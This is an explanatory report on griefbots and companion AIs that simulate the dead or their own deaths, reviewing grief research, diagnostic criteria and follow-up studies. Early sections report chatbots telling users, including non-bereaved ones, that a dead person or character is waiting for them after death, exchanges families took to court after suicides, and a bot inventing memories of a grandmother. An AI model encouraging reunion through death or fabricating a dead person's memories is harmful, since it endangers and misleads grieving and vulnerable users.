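# Companion AIs that simulate death and the afterlife: what bereavement research says

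## How companion AIs enact death, and how grief is diagnosed

A companion AI is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, and some people turn a general assistant such as ChatGPT into a companion by talking to it every day. A companion AI can speak as a dead relative, play out its own death, or promise the user a reunion after the user dies. Hardly anyone has measured what such conversations do to people over months or years. Researchers have studied grief for far longer, and much of what one can say about these systems starts from that research.

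### Three ways a chatbot can enact death

A griefbot is an AI system that simulates a particular dead person. Scientific American lists other names for it, including deadbots, generative ghosts, clonebots and digital zombies. One of the best-known examples began while its subject, Michael Bommer, was dying of colon cancer. In CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief*, Bommer recalled that his wife Anett expected to miss being able to ask him questions. The start-up Eternos took him on as its first client and, Fortune (2024) reported, built an interactive AI version of him within two months for his family to consult.

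A companion AI that isn't modeled on a dead person can also enact its own death. Sometimes this happens in a role-play, where a character tells the user that it has a fatal illness and writes its farewells over several evenings. In other cases the user really does lose the companion they knew, for example when a company closes an app or replaces the model behind a character.

A reunion narrative is a story in which dying is the way to be with a dead person or an AI character. A widow's griefbot might write, in her husband's voice, that he is waiting for her and they will soon be together. A fictional character can also tell a user who isn't bereaved that it is waiting for them and they will soon be together. Families have brought such exchanges to court after deaths by suicide.

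A griefbot may well tell a reunion narrative, but a person can also use a griefbot for years without hearing one. Evidence about whether a familiar voice comforts people therefore doesn't show how an invitation to die affects them.

### How griefbots are made and sold

Most new griefbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue. The maker collects material such as the dead person's messages, emails or transcripts of recordings, or writes a description of how the person talked and what they cared about. The maker then gives the model this material with an instruction to reply as that person, and the model produces a likely reply based on it. Some makers also train the model on the person's writing. Separate programs can imitate the voice from recordings and animate a photograph. In July 2026, CBS News' *AI companies are creating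 "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* described start-ups working from emails, photos and voice recordings.

Some memorial products only replay recordings. StoryFile, a Californian company, records video answers while the person is alive, and its software picks the one that best fits a question. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) chose that term for systems that, by contrast, produce content the person never produced in life. A generative ghost can therefore talk about this morning's news, but it can also make things up. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) recounts a case from a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked with simulations of their dead for at least a month. One woman had used a general-purpose AI platform to build a simulation of her grandmother from her own memories. When she showed the bot a photograph, it replied with a story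 about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the bot had invented it.

As her case shows, people can do this without a specialist company. University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a man named Anthony who made his own "memorial companion" of a cousin, tried to match the cousin's accent, and was still chatting with it about dating and the cousin's blues band almost two years after the death. PYMNTS's *Forever Online* lists Character.ai, a service best known for fictional characters, alongside companies that sell only digital afterlives. Counts of griefbot companies' customers therefore miss an unknown number of users.

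The dedicated market is still growing, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026), broadcast in October. Most of the prices journalists have published are older, and they vary widely. In June 2024 Fortune listed Project December, which charges $10 for a simulated text conversation based on a questionnaire the customer fills in about the dead person; Seance AI, which offered fictional seances free and a recreated voice for $10; and HereAfter AI, which builds a "Life Story Avatar" from a person's own answers and stories. Talking video costs more. *Conversing With the Departed* reports that the Chinese firm Super Brain charged between $1,400 and $2,800 for a basic avatar in a phone app in December 2023, later halved that price, and planned to lower it to about $140. CP24's *How AI-powered ‘deadbots’ are bringing loved ones back to life* (2025) still found companies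 marketing avatars that cost thousands of dollars to grieving families. A newer company, 2wai, began by making avatars for influencers. Baxter's *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?* recounts that it became widely known through a depiction of a family that keeps talking to a grandmother after her death, which many viewers called dystopian.

### Ordinary grief

In *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief*, Gouveia (2024) distinguishes three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Grief is the set of mental, bodily and social reactions to losing someone or something close. Bereavement is the period after the loss. Mourning is the culturally shaped process of adapting to life without what one has lost.

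Grief tends to come in pangs, often after a reminder, and good feelings mix with the painful ones. For most people the pangs gradually ease, and remembering the dead person becomes comfortable. Grief does not follow fixed stages. *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a review in the psychiatric journal *Focus*, reports that studies tracking people for up to three years after a death found several different courses. In the most common, which covers roughly 26% to 45% of bereaved people, grief stays low throughout. Another 30% to 33% have moderate grief soon after the death, and 16% to 20% have high levels.

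Grief can look like depression, and a person can have both. According to Gouveia, a grieving person usually still feels connected to others and can imagine things getting better, while depression is more pervasively isolating. Persistent yearning for the dead person is a sign of grief rather than depression.

### Prolonged grief disorder

For a minority of bereaved people, grief stays intense and disabling. The World Health Organization added prolonged grief disorder to its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) in 2018, and the American Psychiatric Association added a disorder of the same name to its manual, the DSM-5-TR, in 2022. The table gives both sets of criteria in shortened form, following two papers titled *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, one by Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024) and the other by Eisma (2023).

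| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Death of a partner, parent, child or someone else close | Death of someone close |
| Minimum time | More than 6 months of grieving | 12 months since the death (6 for children and adolescents) |
| Core symptom | Longing for the dead person, or persistent preoccupation with them | Intense yearning, or preoccupation with thoughts or memories of the person, nearly daily for the past month |
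| Further symptoms | Intense emotional pain, with ten examples: sadness; guilt; anger; denial; blame; trouble accepting the death; a sense of having lost part of oneself; no positive mood; numbness; trouble with social or other activities. No required number | At least three of eight: identity disruption; disbelief; avoidance of reminders of the death; intense emotional pain; trouble returning to relationships and activities; numbness; a sense that life is meaningless; intense loneliness |
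| Effect on life | Significant impairment | Significant distress or impairment |
| Culture | Grief clearly beyond the norms of the person's culture or religion | The same |
| Exclusions | None in the core description | Another mental disorder, a substance or a medical condition explains the symptoms better |

The ICD-11 wording leaves much to the clinician's judgment. Read most permissively, it requires only one core symptom, one further symptom and impairment, provided the grief has lasted long enough. Treml and colleagues applied the ICD-11 and American definitions to the same group of bereaved Germans. Forty-one people met both, 16 met only the ICD-11 definition and 9 met only the American one. The two definitions agreed more closely when the ICD-11 diagnosis required three further symptoms instead of one.

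Researchers also have no agreed definition of normal grief. Eisma notes that two statistical studies found severe grief to be a more intense form of ordinary grief rather than a separate kind, so any cut-off in months or symptom scores is somewhat arbitrary. Gouveia mentions that Navajo custom limits outward grief to four days, while in Mediterranean societies a widow may mourn for many years, and argues that clinicians should treat the diagnosis as possibly biased toward Western norms until research in more varied settings settles the question. The suffering of people with severe grief is still real. *Prolonged grief disorder* (2025), a review in *The Lancet*, links the condition to high blood pressure, low life satisfaction and higher rates of suicidality, and names psychotherapy as the main treatment.

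### How common it is, and who is at risk

Published estimates of how many bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder range from about 3% to about a quarter, and much of that range comes from how researchers found their participants. Treml and colleagues sent interviewers to randomly selected German households in late 2021 and analysed the answers of 1,062 bereaved people, who had lost someone eight and a half years earlier on average, mostly to a natural death. Individual symptoms were common, with 23.4% often or always longing for the person who had died, but only 4.7% met the DSM-5-TR criteria for the full disorder and 5.4% met the ICD-11 criteria.

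*Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Comtesse, Smid and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 studies with 20,347 participants in 16 countries. The average prevalence was 5% in random or representative samples and 16% in samples of volunteers or people who were easy to reach. People badly affected by a death are probably more willing to join a study about grief. Studies that advertise for griefbot users are likely to attract the same kind of participant.

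*Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies and estimated that roughly one in four bereaved people had the disorder. *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* (Eisma, 2026) objected that at least ten of the 13 studies used convenience samples, that six used questionnaires older than the current criteria, and that one Chinese sample with very high scores seems to have been counted twice. Eisma puts the rate in representative samples at 3% to 4%. Taking the German figures into account as well, 3% to 5% of bereaved adults is a fair working estimate.

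The risk of prolonged grief disorder depends heavily on the manner of death. Comtesse and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses that used older definitions of the disorder. One found a rate of 9.8% after mainly non-violent deaths, and the other found 49% after unnatural deaths such as homicides and disasters. Both figures are probably too high for the reasons above, but that would not easily explain the gap between them. Losing a child is another strong risk factor. In a national Swedish sample cited in Eisma's 2023 article, about one in three parents whose child had died of cancer probably had the disorder. Losing a partner and being older also raise the risk. *Prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR* followed bereaved people over time and found that those who met every criterion except the time requirement before the first anniversary were much more likely to have the disorder later. The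 other best predictors were lower education, a child's death and a violent death.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most grief studies use questionnaires, and three recur. One is the PG-13-R. *Prolonged Grief Symptoms among Suicide-Loss Survivors* describes its ten items, which match the DSM-5-TR symptoms and are each rated from 1 to 5, and its three yes-or-no questions about the loss, the time since the loss, and impairment. Prigerson, one of the scale's developers, writes in *Special Report*, a guide for psychiatrists, that a total of 30 or more calls for further evaluation.

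The Traumatic Grief Inventory–Self Report Plus (TGI-SR+) covers the criteria in both manuals with 22 items, also rated 1 to 5. Researchers can apply the diagnostic rules item by item, counting a symptom as present if it is rated 4 ("often") or higher. They can also add up the ratings, and a total above 70 indicates clinically relevant grief, according to *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*. One item, which counts towards neither diagnosis, asks about a desire to die in order to be with the dead person. Of the bereaved Germans, 39 (3.7%) reported feeling this often or always.

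The oldest of the three, the Inventory of Complicated Grief, is scored from 0 to 76, and studies such as *Healing grief* use a threshold of above 25. The inventory includes many symptoms that neither manual lists.

A score on any of these measures is not a diagnosis, which requires a clinical interview. In *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief*, Stroebe, Schut and Eisma (2024) found that the 22 articles on prevalence they examined generally did not use clinical interviews, which probably inflates the rates. When a study reports that some participants "had" prolonged grief disorder, it usually means that they scored above a cutoff.

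The inventory's name uses an older term. Stroebe and colleagues explain that "complicated grief" once covered chronic grief as well as grief that seemed delayed, inhibited or absent. "Prolonged grief" has largely replaced it, but much of the earlier research on therapy and on mourners' bonds with the dead uses the older term. In *The efficacy of complicated grief therapy for DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder*, Mauro, Tumasian and colleagues (2022) describe complicated grief as corresponding "in many respects" to the new diagnosis. The older studies are therefore still useful, though their percentages do not carry over to the current criteria.

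All of this research concerns people who have lost another human being, and only some users of companion AIs have, such as a man who talks to a simulation of his late wife. A user whose companion disappeared when an app closed may well be grieving in Gouveia's broad sense, which includes the loss of a job or a relationship, but cannot meet either manual's criteria because no person has died. A lonely teenager to whom a fictional character promises a life together after death may not be mourning anyone. Grief research applies most directly to the bereaved user and only by analogy to the others. For someone in the teenager's position, research on suicide is probably the better guide.

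## What theories of grief predict about a simulation that answers

Grief theories deal with photographs, belongings, memories and the feeling that a dead person is near. Almost none were written with chatbots in mind, so applying them to griefbots requires inference. The theories are easiest to compare on a single hypothetical case, a woman whose husband died fourteen months ago. Every night at about ten she opens a griefbot that runs on his old messages and asks how its day was. It replies that it spent the afternoon in the garden and that the tomatoes are nearly ripe, then asks about her day.

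This is quite different from looking through an album, because the afternoon in the garden never happened and nobody is remembering it. A photograph of her husband wouldn't answer her, but the simulation replies in the present tense, and nothing in the reply acknowledges that he is dead.

### The advice to let go

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists and psychiatrists thought that mourners had to detach from the dead person. The idea goes back to Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay *Mourning and Melancholia*. In Freud's account, the mourner checks each memory and hope against reality, finds each time that the loved person no longer exists, and gradually withdraws the emotional energy invested in them. The mourner is then free to love someone else. Freud expected people to resist this, in extreme cases by clinging to the dead person through hallucinations. As Klass and Steffen recount in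 *Continuing Bonds in Bereavement*, the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann carried the idea beyond psychoanalysis in 1944, when he defined acute grief as a psychiatric syndrome. The idea of detachment soon became common wisdom, and people took a widow's remarriage as evidence that she was over her grief.

Some clinicians applied the theory harshly. Silverman and Klass (1996), in *Continuing Bonds*, quote a popular 1957 book that told readers to actively oppose any attempt to keep up ties with the dead. They also describe "regriefing", a treatment in which a therapist spoke to a 16-year-old girl about her mother, who had died by suicide, as a decaying object made of skin, muscle and bone. Its inventor later gave it up. Some later stage theories also included detachment. According to *Living with loss* (Duffy and Wild, 2023), the psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed five stages in 1980: shock, protest,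 despair, detachment and reorganisation of the personality.

If this theory is right, the griefbot harms the widow whatever it says, because every evening she renews an attachment she needs to give up. A bot that spoke only about their honeymoon would be nearly as bad as one that talks about tomatoes.

The theory had little support, though. Silverman and Klass point out that Freud never applied it to grief after a significant death, and his own experience of loss did not fit it. Nine years after his daughter Sophie died, he wrote to a friend whose son had just died that a mourner remains inconsolable and never finds a substitute. He added that this was how it should be, because it keeps the love going.

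### A bond that continues

In the 1980s several researchers reported that people who seemed to have adjusted well to a death had not cut their ties with the dead person. Dennis Klass, who had spent years with a self-help group of bereaved parents, was one of the people who drew a new theory from such findings. In a published conversation, Steffen and Klass describe how Klass tried to explain what the parents told him with conventional theories, discarded them, and found a better fit in Japanese ancestor rituals. In 1996 he, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman edited the book that gave continuing bonds their name. Its opening chapter proposes that people resolve their grief partly by maintaining a bond with the person who died.

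A continuing bond is a mourner's lasting inner relationship with someone who has died. Eisma and Nguyen (2022), in *How we continue bonds with deceased persons*, give examples such as adopting the dead person's values, treating them as a role model and seeking their guidance. Klass and Steffen write that the relationship keeps its whole history after the death, but that roles shift, and survivors can sometimes reshape the bond in ways they could not while the person was alive. For example, a daughter might make peace with a father who always interrupted her.

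Klass and Steffen call bonds "not simply mental constructs", since the dead can remain significant members of a family or a community. They also count a sense of the dead person's presence, and a belief that the person still influences events, as signs of an active bond. Contributors to their book disagree about whether the dead exist in any form that could respond, but a continuing bond does not depend on a reply.

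Rubin, Manevich and Yehene (2024), in *Continuing Bonds in Marriage, Death and Divorce*, make the difference clearer by comparing widowed, married and divorced people. A wife carries a mental picture of her husband whether he is alive or dead. While he is alive, both of them keep adding to the relationship through what they say and do, but after his death it depends almost entirely on what she carries in her mind. Their example is Carol, whose husband Joseph died two years earlier, after more than 25 years of marriage. She talks to him and sometimes hears him in her head, offering suggestions or chiding her, and she calls him "my version of Joe that appears from within me".

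Carol supplies both sides of the conversation, so everything her Joe tells her comes from what she knows about him. The widow with the griefbot again has someone who adds to the relationship, but the additions come from a language model, and she has to reconcile invented details, such as tomatoes he never grew, with her own version of her husband.

#### Does the theory support griefbots?

People who defend griefbots often appeal to continuing bonds theory, which does give them one good argument. If Carol's conversations with Joseph are a normal part of grief, then talking to a dead husband doesn't prove that someone is ill. A critic whose only objection to griefbots is that it does is relying on the older theory.

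Klass and Steffen warn against moving from calling continuing bonds with the dead pathological to calling them normal, and from there to calling them good. Klass (2006), in *Continuing Conversation about Continuing Bonds*, concluded from the evidence that it is too simple to say that bonds either help or hinder adjustment. Stroebe and Schut (2005), in *To continue or relinquish bonds*, reviewed the research and could not conclude that either keeping or relinquishing a bond is generally helpful. A company therefore can't show that its griefbot benefits mourners merely by showing that it maintains a bond.

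A private chat with a griefbot also leaves out other people, whose role the theory's proponents emphasise. Klass and Steffen quote the sociologist Tony Walter, for whom the purpose of grief is to build a lasting biography of the dead person, mainly by talking with others who knew them. The widow's sister-in-law knew her husband and can tell her that he hated gardening, whereas the griefbot has only the material that someone gave it. A simulation that a whole family consults and argues about might come closer to what Walter describes.

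The theory is also poor at predicting outcomes. Klass and Steffen say most of their contributors avoid questions of diagnosis and are reluctant to see pathology in grief as more than a cultural matter. That is reasonable for scholars who saw an earlier theory hurt mourners, but their position is consistent with the widow getting better or worse. In *The deceased child in the psychic and social worlds of bereaved parents*, Klass argued for keeping scholarly and popular understandings of these bonds apart, and the claim that continuing bonds theory endorses griefbots belongs to the popular understanding.

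According to the theory, a mourner's bond with the dead normally changes as the mourner's life does. If the widow is still asking the griefbot the same question three years from now and getting much the same answer, that may be a sign that it is keeping the relationship from changing.

### Inside the mourner or outside

The psychologist Nigel Field and his colleagues drew on Bowlby's attachment theory to make firmer predictions. In that theory, people rely on a few others as a safe haven when they are distressed and as a secure base from which to explore the world. Field, Gao and Paderna (2005), in *Continuing Bonds in Bereavement*, proposed that people normally express a bond with the dead in different ways over time, and that a harmful bond can be recognised by its departure from that course. On this view, setting a place at the table for a dead husband might be a weak sign of harm in the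 first week and a much stronger one in the fifth year.

*Continuing bonds, risk factors for complicated grief, and adjustment to bereavement* (Field and Filanosky, 2010) distinguished two kinds of bond in an online survey of 502 bereaved people. In an internalised bond, the mourner draws on the dead person as a secure base that supports the mourner's independence. An externalised bond involves illusions or hallucinations of the dead person, such as hearing their voice. *Experiencing the presence of someone who has died* (Hewson, 2024) explains the difference in terms of memory. The mourner has absorbed an internalised bond into their life story, whereas in an externalised bond the dead person still seems present in the world.

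Hewson cites estimates that between 47% and 82% of bereaved people have at least one externalised experience of sensing the dead person, and most of them find it comforting. A minority fear they are going mad or feel overwhelmed by grief. Follow-up studies can test whether externalised bonds lead to worse grief later.

The griefbot doesn't fit well as either an internalised or an externalised bond. The widow is not hallucinating, since anyone could read the words on her screen, and she knows that a program wrote them. But her comfort comes from something outside her that appears to have its own daily life, which puts the griefbot nearer to an externalised bond. On Field's account, it would be a concern if, long after the death, she could find comfort in her husband only while the app was running.

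An outage would help show whether a griefbot has displaced a woman's inner sense of the man she is mourning. If the service fails for a week and on the second night she catches herself thinking of what he would have said about it, the griefbot has probably not displaced that sense and may even have refreshed it. If she can't call him to mind at all and spends the week in a panic, she depends on the program for something that mourners usually come to do for themselves.

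### Time for the loss and time for the rest of life

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut put less weight on the kind of bond and more on how a mourner divides their effort. *The dual process model of coping with bereavement* (2010) describes the model they published in 1999 to overcome the limits of earlier theories. Loss-oriented coping means confronting the death and the pain it brings. Restoration-oriented coping means dealing with the problems the death has created, such as running a household alone or finding company. A mourner who is coping well moves back and forth between the two. Since nobody can do both at once, putting grief aside for an evening is part of coping.

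This model gives no reason to object to the griefbot itself. Ten minutes a night would leave the widow plenty of time to cry, see her friends and sort out the pension, but three hours would not. The nightly chat is hard to classify. It seems loss-oriented because it concerns her husband, but reading about the garden doesn't make her confront his death or her pain, and it doesn't help her live without him either. It may be a rest from both kinds of work, and the model would predict trouble only if the rest took up most of her free time. She could also use the griefbot for restoration. If she asked how her husband used to bleed the radiators, and his messages happened to cover it, she would learn to do one of his jobs.

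The content of the conversation matters more in the psychologist Robert Neimeyer's meaning reconstruction approach. A death can break the story a person uses to understand their life, and Neimeyer sees grieving as rebuilding that story. The mourner has to make sense of both the death and the relationship, including whatever the two people left unsettled. Duffy and Wild note that earlier stage models tended to treat the mourner as passive, while Neimeyer and his colleagues regard grief as an active process, both personal and social. Neimeyer and Hooghe (2017) followed a therapy session closely to show how attention to the client's relationship with the dead person can guide the exchange between therapist and client.

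Meaning reconstruction implies that the most serious conversations with a griefbot offer the most help and also carry the most risk. Small talk about the garden gives the widow little to rebuild with. She might get further by asking whether her husband was angry with her in the last months, or whether he was glad they had moved north. But like the woman in the Fudan University study, she may be unable to tell what the bot has made up. If it tells her that her husband never forgave her, or that he always had, she may build that into her account of the marriage.

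### Staying close as a way of not knowing

Paul Boelen and his colleagues started from a clinical puzzle, which was why some people's grief does not ease. Boelen and van den Bout (2010), in *Anxious and Depressive Avoidance and Symptoms of Prolonged Grief*, set out the cognitive-behavioural model that came of this work. It attributes prolonged grief to three processes that feed one another:

- **Poor integration.** The mourner has not connected the fact of the death with the rest of what they know about themselves and the dead person. The loss goes on seeming unreal, as if the separation might still be reversible.
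- **Negative thinking.** The mourner believes that life has no purpose now, or reads their own grief as a sign of looming breakdown. One questionnaire item has the mourner agree that fully realising what the death means would drive them crazy.
- **Avoidance.** In anxious avoidance, people stay away from whatever confronts them with the reality of the loss. In depressive avoidance, they drop activities that could help them adjust, because these seem pointless or too hard.

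Anxious avoidance can take the form of thinking about the person who died. One of the four items that measure it in Boelen and van den Bout's questionnaire describes deliberately calling up happy memories to avoid thinking about the fact that the person is dead and will never return. In their sample of 161 mourners, this item fitted the scale less well than the other three but still belonged on it.

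The widow's griefbot could contribute to all three processes. Each report of her husband's afternoon in the garden gives her a little more evidence that he is still somewhere, and the effect may resemble ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. If she believes that facing his death would break her, the nightly chat keeps her from finding out that it wouldn't. If she stays home for it, she also gives up evenings she might have spent with other people. Eisma and Nguyen's summary says the model applies to *excessive* closeness to the dead, but the model doesn't specify how much is excessive.

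Fiona Maccallum and Richard Bryant's cognitive attachment model puts more emphasis on closeness to the dead person. According to Eisma and Nguyen's summary, seeking that closeness can increase distress, keep the mourner from forming new attachments, and reinforce an identity built around the person who died. Thomsen et al. (2024) describe the mourner's identity as merging with the deceased. People with an anxious attachment style, who are quick to fear rejection and abandonment, seek closeness more often and so are at higher risk.

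On this model, a widow who has always needed a lot of reassurance would be both the most likely to open a griefbot every night and the most harmed by it. A simulated husband is never out, tired or cross, so it would meet her need for reassurance too readily. It would also address her as a wife every night, and she would keep answering as one. Rubin and colleagues describe the couple as part of the deep personal identity of most people who stay married, so a widow starts out with some merging of identity, which is not in itself a symptom. It would become a problem if it failed to loosen.

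In both models, closeness to the dead can maintain grief, but the evidence for them concerns behaviour that gets no reply from the dead person or a simulation of them. Eisma and Nguyen developed a questionnaire on proximity-seeking, which is behaviour meant to help someone feel close to the dead person. Its six items cover cherishing belongings, looking at photographs or videos, commemorating the person, making or doing things in their name, talking about them with others, and visiting places that recall them.

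### Approach and avoidance together

Research had linked severe grief to both avoiding reminders and seeking them, which Eisma and Lenferink (2023), in *Co-occurrence of approach and avoidance in prolonged grief*, call "grief's paradox". Therapists should encourage mourners to face reminders if avoiding them prolongs grief, but should do something closer to the opposite if seeking them does.

A mourner may seek out everything connected with the dead person and still avoid the fact that the separation is permanent. Repeatedly going over how the death might have been prevented, longing for a reunion, or dwelling on old photographs can all keep that fact out of mind. These habits persist because they ease pain for a while and bring feelings of loyalty and closeness. In the longer run, according to the hypothesis, they make the loss harder to absorb.

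Eisma and Lenferink tested part of this on 288 Dutch adults who had been bereaved more than a year earlier. The participants answered questionnaires about three forms of approach (yearning, rumination and proximity-seeking) and two of avoidance (avoiding the reality of the loss, and avoiding painful inner experiences in general). The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, and found three groups.

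| Group | People | Probable prolonged grief disorder (DSM-5-TR) |
|---|---|---|
| Low approach, low avoidance | 98 | 2 (2%) |
| High approach, low avoidance | 79 | 8 (10%) |
| High approach, high avoidance | 111 | 82 (74%) |

The hypothesis predicts the gap between the last two rows. Many people kept close to the dead without showing signs of the disorder, as long as they weren't also avoiding something.

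However, proximity-seeking, the behaviour in the study that most resembles talking to a simulation, did not correlate significantly with either form of avoidance. It was also the only one of the five measures that did not help distinguish the groups. If anything, it was more typical of the group with high approach and low avoidance. Eisma and Lenferink concede that this is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis. Boelen and van den Bout had earlier found a moderate correlation, 0.41, between anxious avoidance and a two-item measure of keeping up a bond. They recruited through counsellors, therapists and clergy, while Eisma and Lenferink advertised on Google, so the link may be stronger among mourners who have already looked for help. The Dutch study was also a single survey, so it can't show whether avoidance came before or after severe grief, and its yearning questions overlap with the symptoms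 of the disorder.

Even so, the hypothesis is useful because it distinguishes between two widows whose chat logs are identical. One talks easily about her husband's death, has given away his coats, and likes to chat with the griefbot at the end of the day. The other still pays for his phone contract and leaves the room when somebody says "died". The hypothesis predicts trouble for the second woman, because the present-tense replies help her avoid the fact that he is dead, which she cannot bear. If the first woman is struggling too, Eisma and Lenferink's findings suggest that she would benefit more from resuming activities and relationships than from confronting the loss.

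### What would tell the theories apart

Nearly all of these theories are compatible with the widow feeling better after talking to the griefbot. On Eisma and Lenferink's account, that relief would keep a harmful habit going. Even a large survey in which griefbot users report comfort therefore can't show which theory is right. The theories also largely agree, for different reasons, that a griefbot is bad for her if it replaces friends, work and sleep.

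The theories disagree about how the tense of the bot's replies affects grief. Suppose researchers gave some widows a griefbot like the one in the example and gave others a version that talks only about the past and says openly that the husband has died. Both groups chat for the same length of time each night, and the researchers follow them for a year. The table gives each theory's most likely prediction.

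| Theory | Present-tense griefbot compared with the one that acknowledges the death | Who does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Both prolong grief | Anyone who keeps using it |
| Continuing bonds | No firm prediction | Depends on family and culture |
| Field's attachment account | Worse, if it keeps the husband outside her | People who can't find comfort without it long after the death |
| Dual process | Little difference | People whose chats crowd out either kind of coping |
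| Meaning reconstruction | Worse, because it gives her less to make sense of | People who accept invented answers about the relationship |
| Cognitive-behavioural model and approach-avoidance hypothesis | Clearly worse | People who avoid the fact of the death |
| Cognitive attachment | Both harmful, since both offer closeness | People with an anxious attachment style |

If the two griefbots had the same effect, that would be evidence against the idea that people use closeness to avoid the fact of death, at least for this technology. If only the present-tense version did harm, the maker might be able to fix it just by changing the language model's instructions.

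Without such a trial, researchers could still learn a good deal from the order of events. People may use a griefbot more because their grief is getting worse, and a single survey would then make the griefbot look like the cause. Researchers could instead ask the same widows every month how real the death feels, how much they use the griefbot and how severe their grief is, and see which changes first. The cognitive-behavioural model predicts that heavy use comes first, then the death begins to feel less real, and only after that does grief worsen or stop easing.

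## Follow-up studies of mourners who stay close to the dead

Psychologists have followed mourners for months or years to find out which comes first, closeness to the dead or severe grief. Their participants kept the dead person's belongings, looked at photographs, visited graves or felt the dead person in the room. These studies are the closest there is to long-term evidence about griefbots, though none of them involved a chatbot.

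### Comfort for most, distress for a minority

Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement*, reviewed 79 studies of about 13,366 bereaved adults. They counted almost anything that maintains a tie with the dead as a continuing bond, from treasuring possessions to hearing a voice or visiting a medium. Thirty-eight of the studies were quantitative, 34 used interviews and other qualitative material, and seven combined the two.

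Most people in these studies found their bond with the dead person comforting, and some found it useful. Mourners who heard or sensed the person described reminders to do chores and advice on unfamiliar tasks. They valued this help most when they were lonely. The comfort was usually mixed with sadness, because hearing a familiar voice also reminds mourners that the person is gone. When people heard the voice soon after the death, comfort could give way to stronger grief. Online memorial pages eased users' fear of forgetting, but users also dreaded losing the person a second time if someone deleted the content.

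For a minority, the bond was distressing. This happened more often when the mourner had depended heavily on the dead person or had been in conflict with them, and when the death was sudden or violent. The same object can also bring both comfort and distress. Eisma and Nguyen mention a survey of 294 mothers who had lost an infant and kept some of the baby's things, which they said comforted them. Hewson and colleagues report from the same survey that 26.4% of the mothers connected such objects with heightened distress.

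The reviewers advise against discouraging these bonds but, like Stroebe and Schut in 2005, do not conclude that people who keep a bond recover better than people who let go. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show how a bond affects people in the long run, or whether distress leads people to hold on more tightly. Roughly three quarters of the participants were women, and White and Christian mourners were overrepresented. Only a few of the quantitative studies reported response rates, so the review may have missed people who found their bond too painful to discuss with a researcher.

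### Following the same people

The earliest follow-up studies were small. One, summarised by Eisma and Nguyen, followed 39 bereaved people over five years, and stronger bonds with the dead were associated with more severe grief. In another, widows repeatedly reported their moods during daily life. Continuing the bond was associated with negative mood four months after the death, and with both negative and positive mood two years after it. It also predicted a later worsening of mood, but only among the more recent widows.

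Boelen, Stroebe and colleagues (2006), in *Continuing bonds and grief*, compared different kinds of bond in 56 mourners, first at 7 to 12 months after the death and again nine months later. After accounting for initial symptoms, they found that keeping up the bond through memories strongly predicted later grief, while using the dead person's possessions predicted it only weakly. Later papers have emphasised the possessions instead. Eisma and Nguyen cite the study only for that result, and Hewson and colleagues list it among studies in which possessions were associated with worse grief than memories were. A sample of 56 is too small to rank the two kinds of bond securely, and it would be unwise to use the study to argue that a griefbot is safer or riskier than keeping the dead person's clothes.

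In *Continuing bonds in adjustment to bereavement* (2012), Stroebe, Abakoumkin and colleagues questioned 60 bereaved spouses three times in the first two years to learn whether the effect of a bond depends on how suddenly the partner died. People who had lost a partner unexpectedly and kept a strong bond were the least well adapted, and they remained so. People with an equally strong bond who had expected the death suffered at first but improved. Those with weaker bonds had fewer problems whether or not they had expected the death.

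So a strong bond did not stop people from recovering if they had expected the death. The result for weaker ties is hard to interpret, because a widow with a weak tie to her husband may have let go of him successfully, or she may never have been very close to him and so had less to grieve. Sixty people is also a small sample for this kind of comparison, and the finding about sudden deaths needs a larger study before anyone bases a warning label on it.

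### Which comes first

Larger studies often use a cross-lagged analysis, which tests both whether seeking closeness to the dead predicts later grief and whether grief predicts seeking closeness later. Suppose two widowers have equally severe grief in March, but one handles his wife's things every day and the other seldom does. If the first man's grief is worse than the second's in September, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of mourners, then closeness predicts later grief beyond what earlier grief predicts. To test the second prediction, researchers compare mourners who seek closeness equally often in March but differ in grief, and see which of them seek it more often in September.

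Smith, Wild and Ehlers (2024), in *From loss to disorder*, followed 275 people from the Oxford Grief Study. They filled in questionnaires within six months of a death, then again 6 and 12 months later, and about three quarters answered each follow-up. The researchers measured proximity-seeking, avoidance, and two kinds of rumination, about the circumstances of the loss and about its injustice.

The table gives their results for DSM-5-TR symptoms. A coefficient of 0.21 means that, of two people with the same earlier symptoms, the one who was a standard deviation higher on proximity-seeking tended to have symptoms about a fifth of a standard deviation higher at the next survey. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ from one another.)

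| Way of coping | Predicts symptoms at 6–12 months | Predicts symptoms at 12–18 months | Symptoms predict it at 6–12 months | Symptoms predict it at 12–18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity-seeking | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Avoidance | Not significant | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Rumination on the loss | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.13 | 0.20 | Not significant |
| Rumination on injustice | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.15 | 0.18 | Not significant |

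Of the four, only proximity-seeking has a significant result in every column. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a vicious cycle in which painful grief drives people to seek closeness, which keeps the grief from easing. The effect on symptoms looks larger in the second interval than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that closeness becomes more harmful over time.

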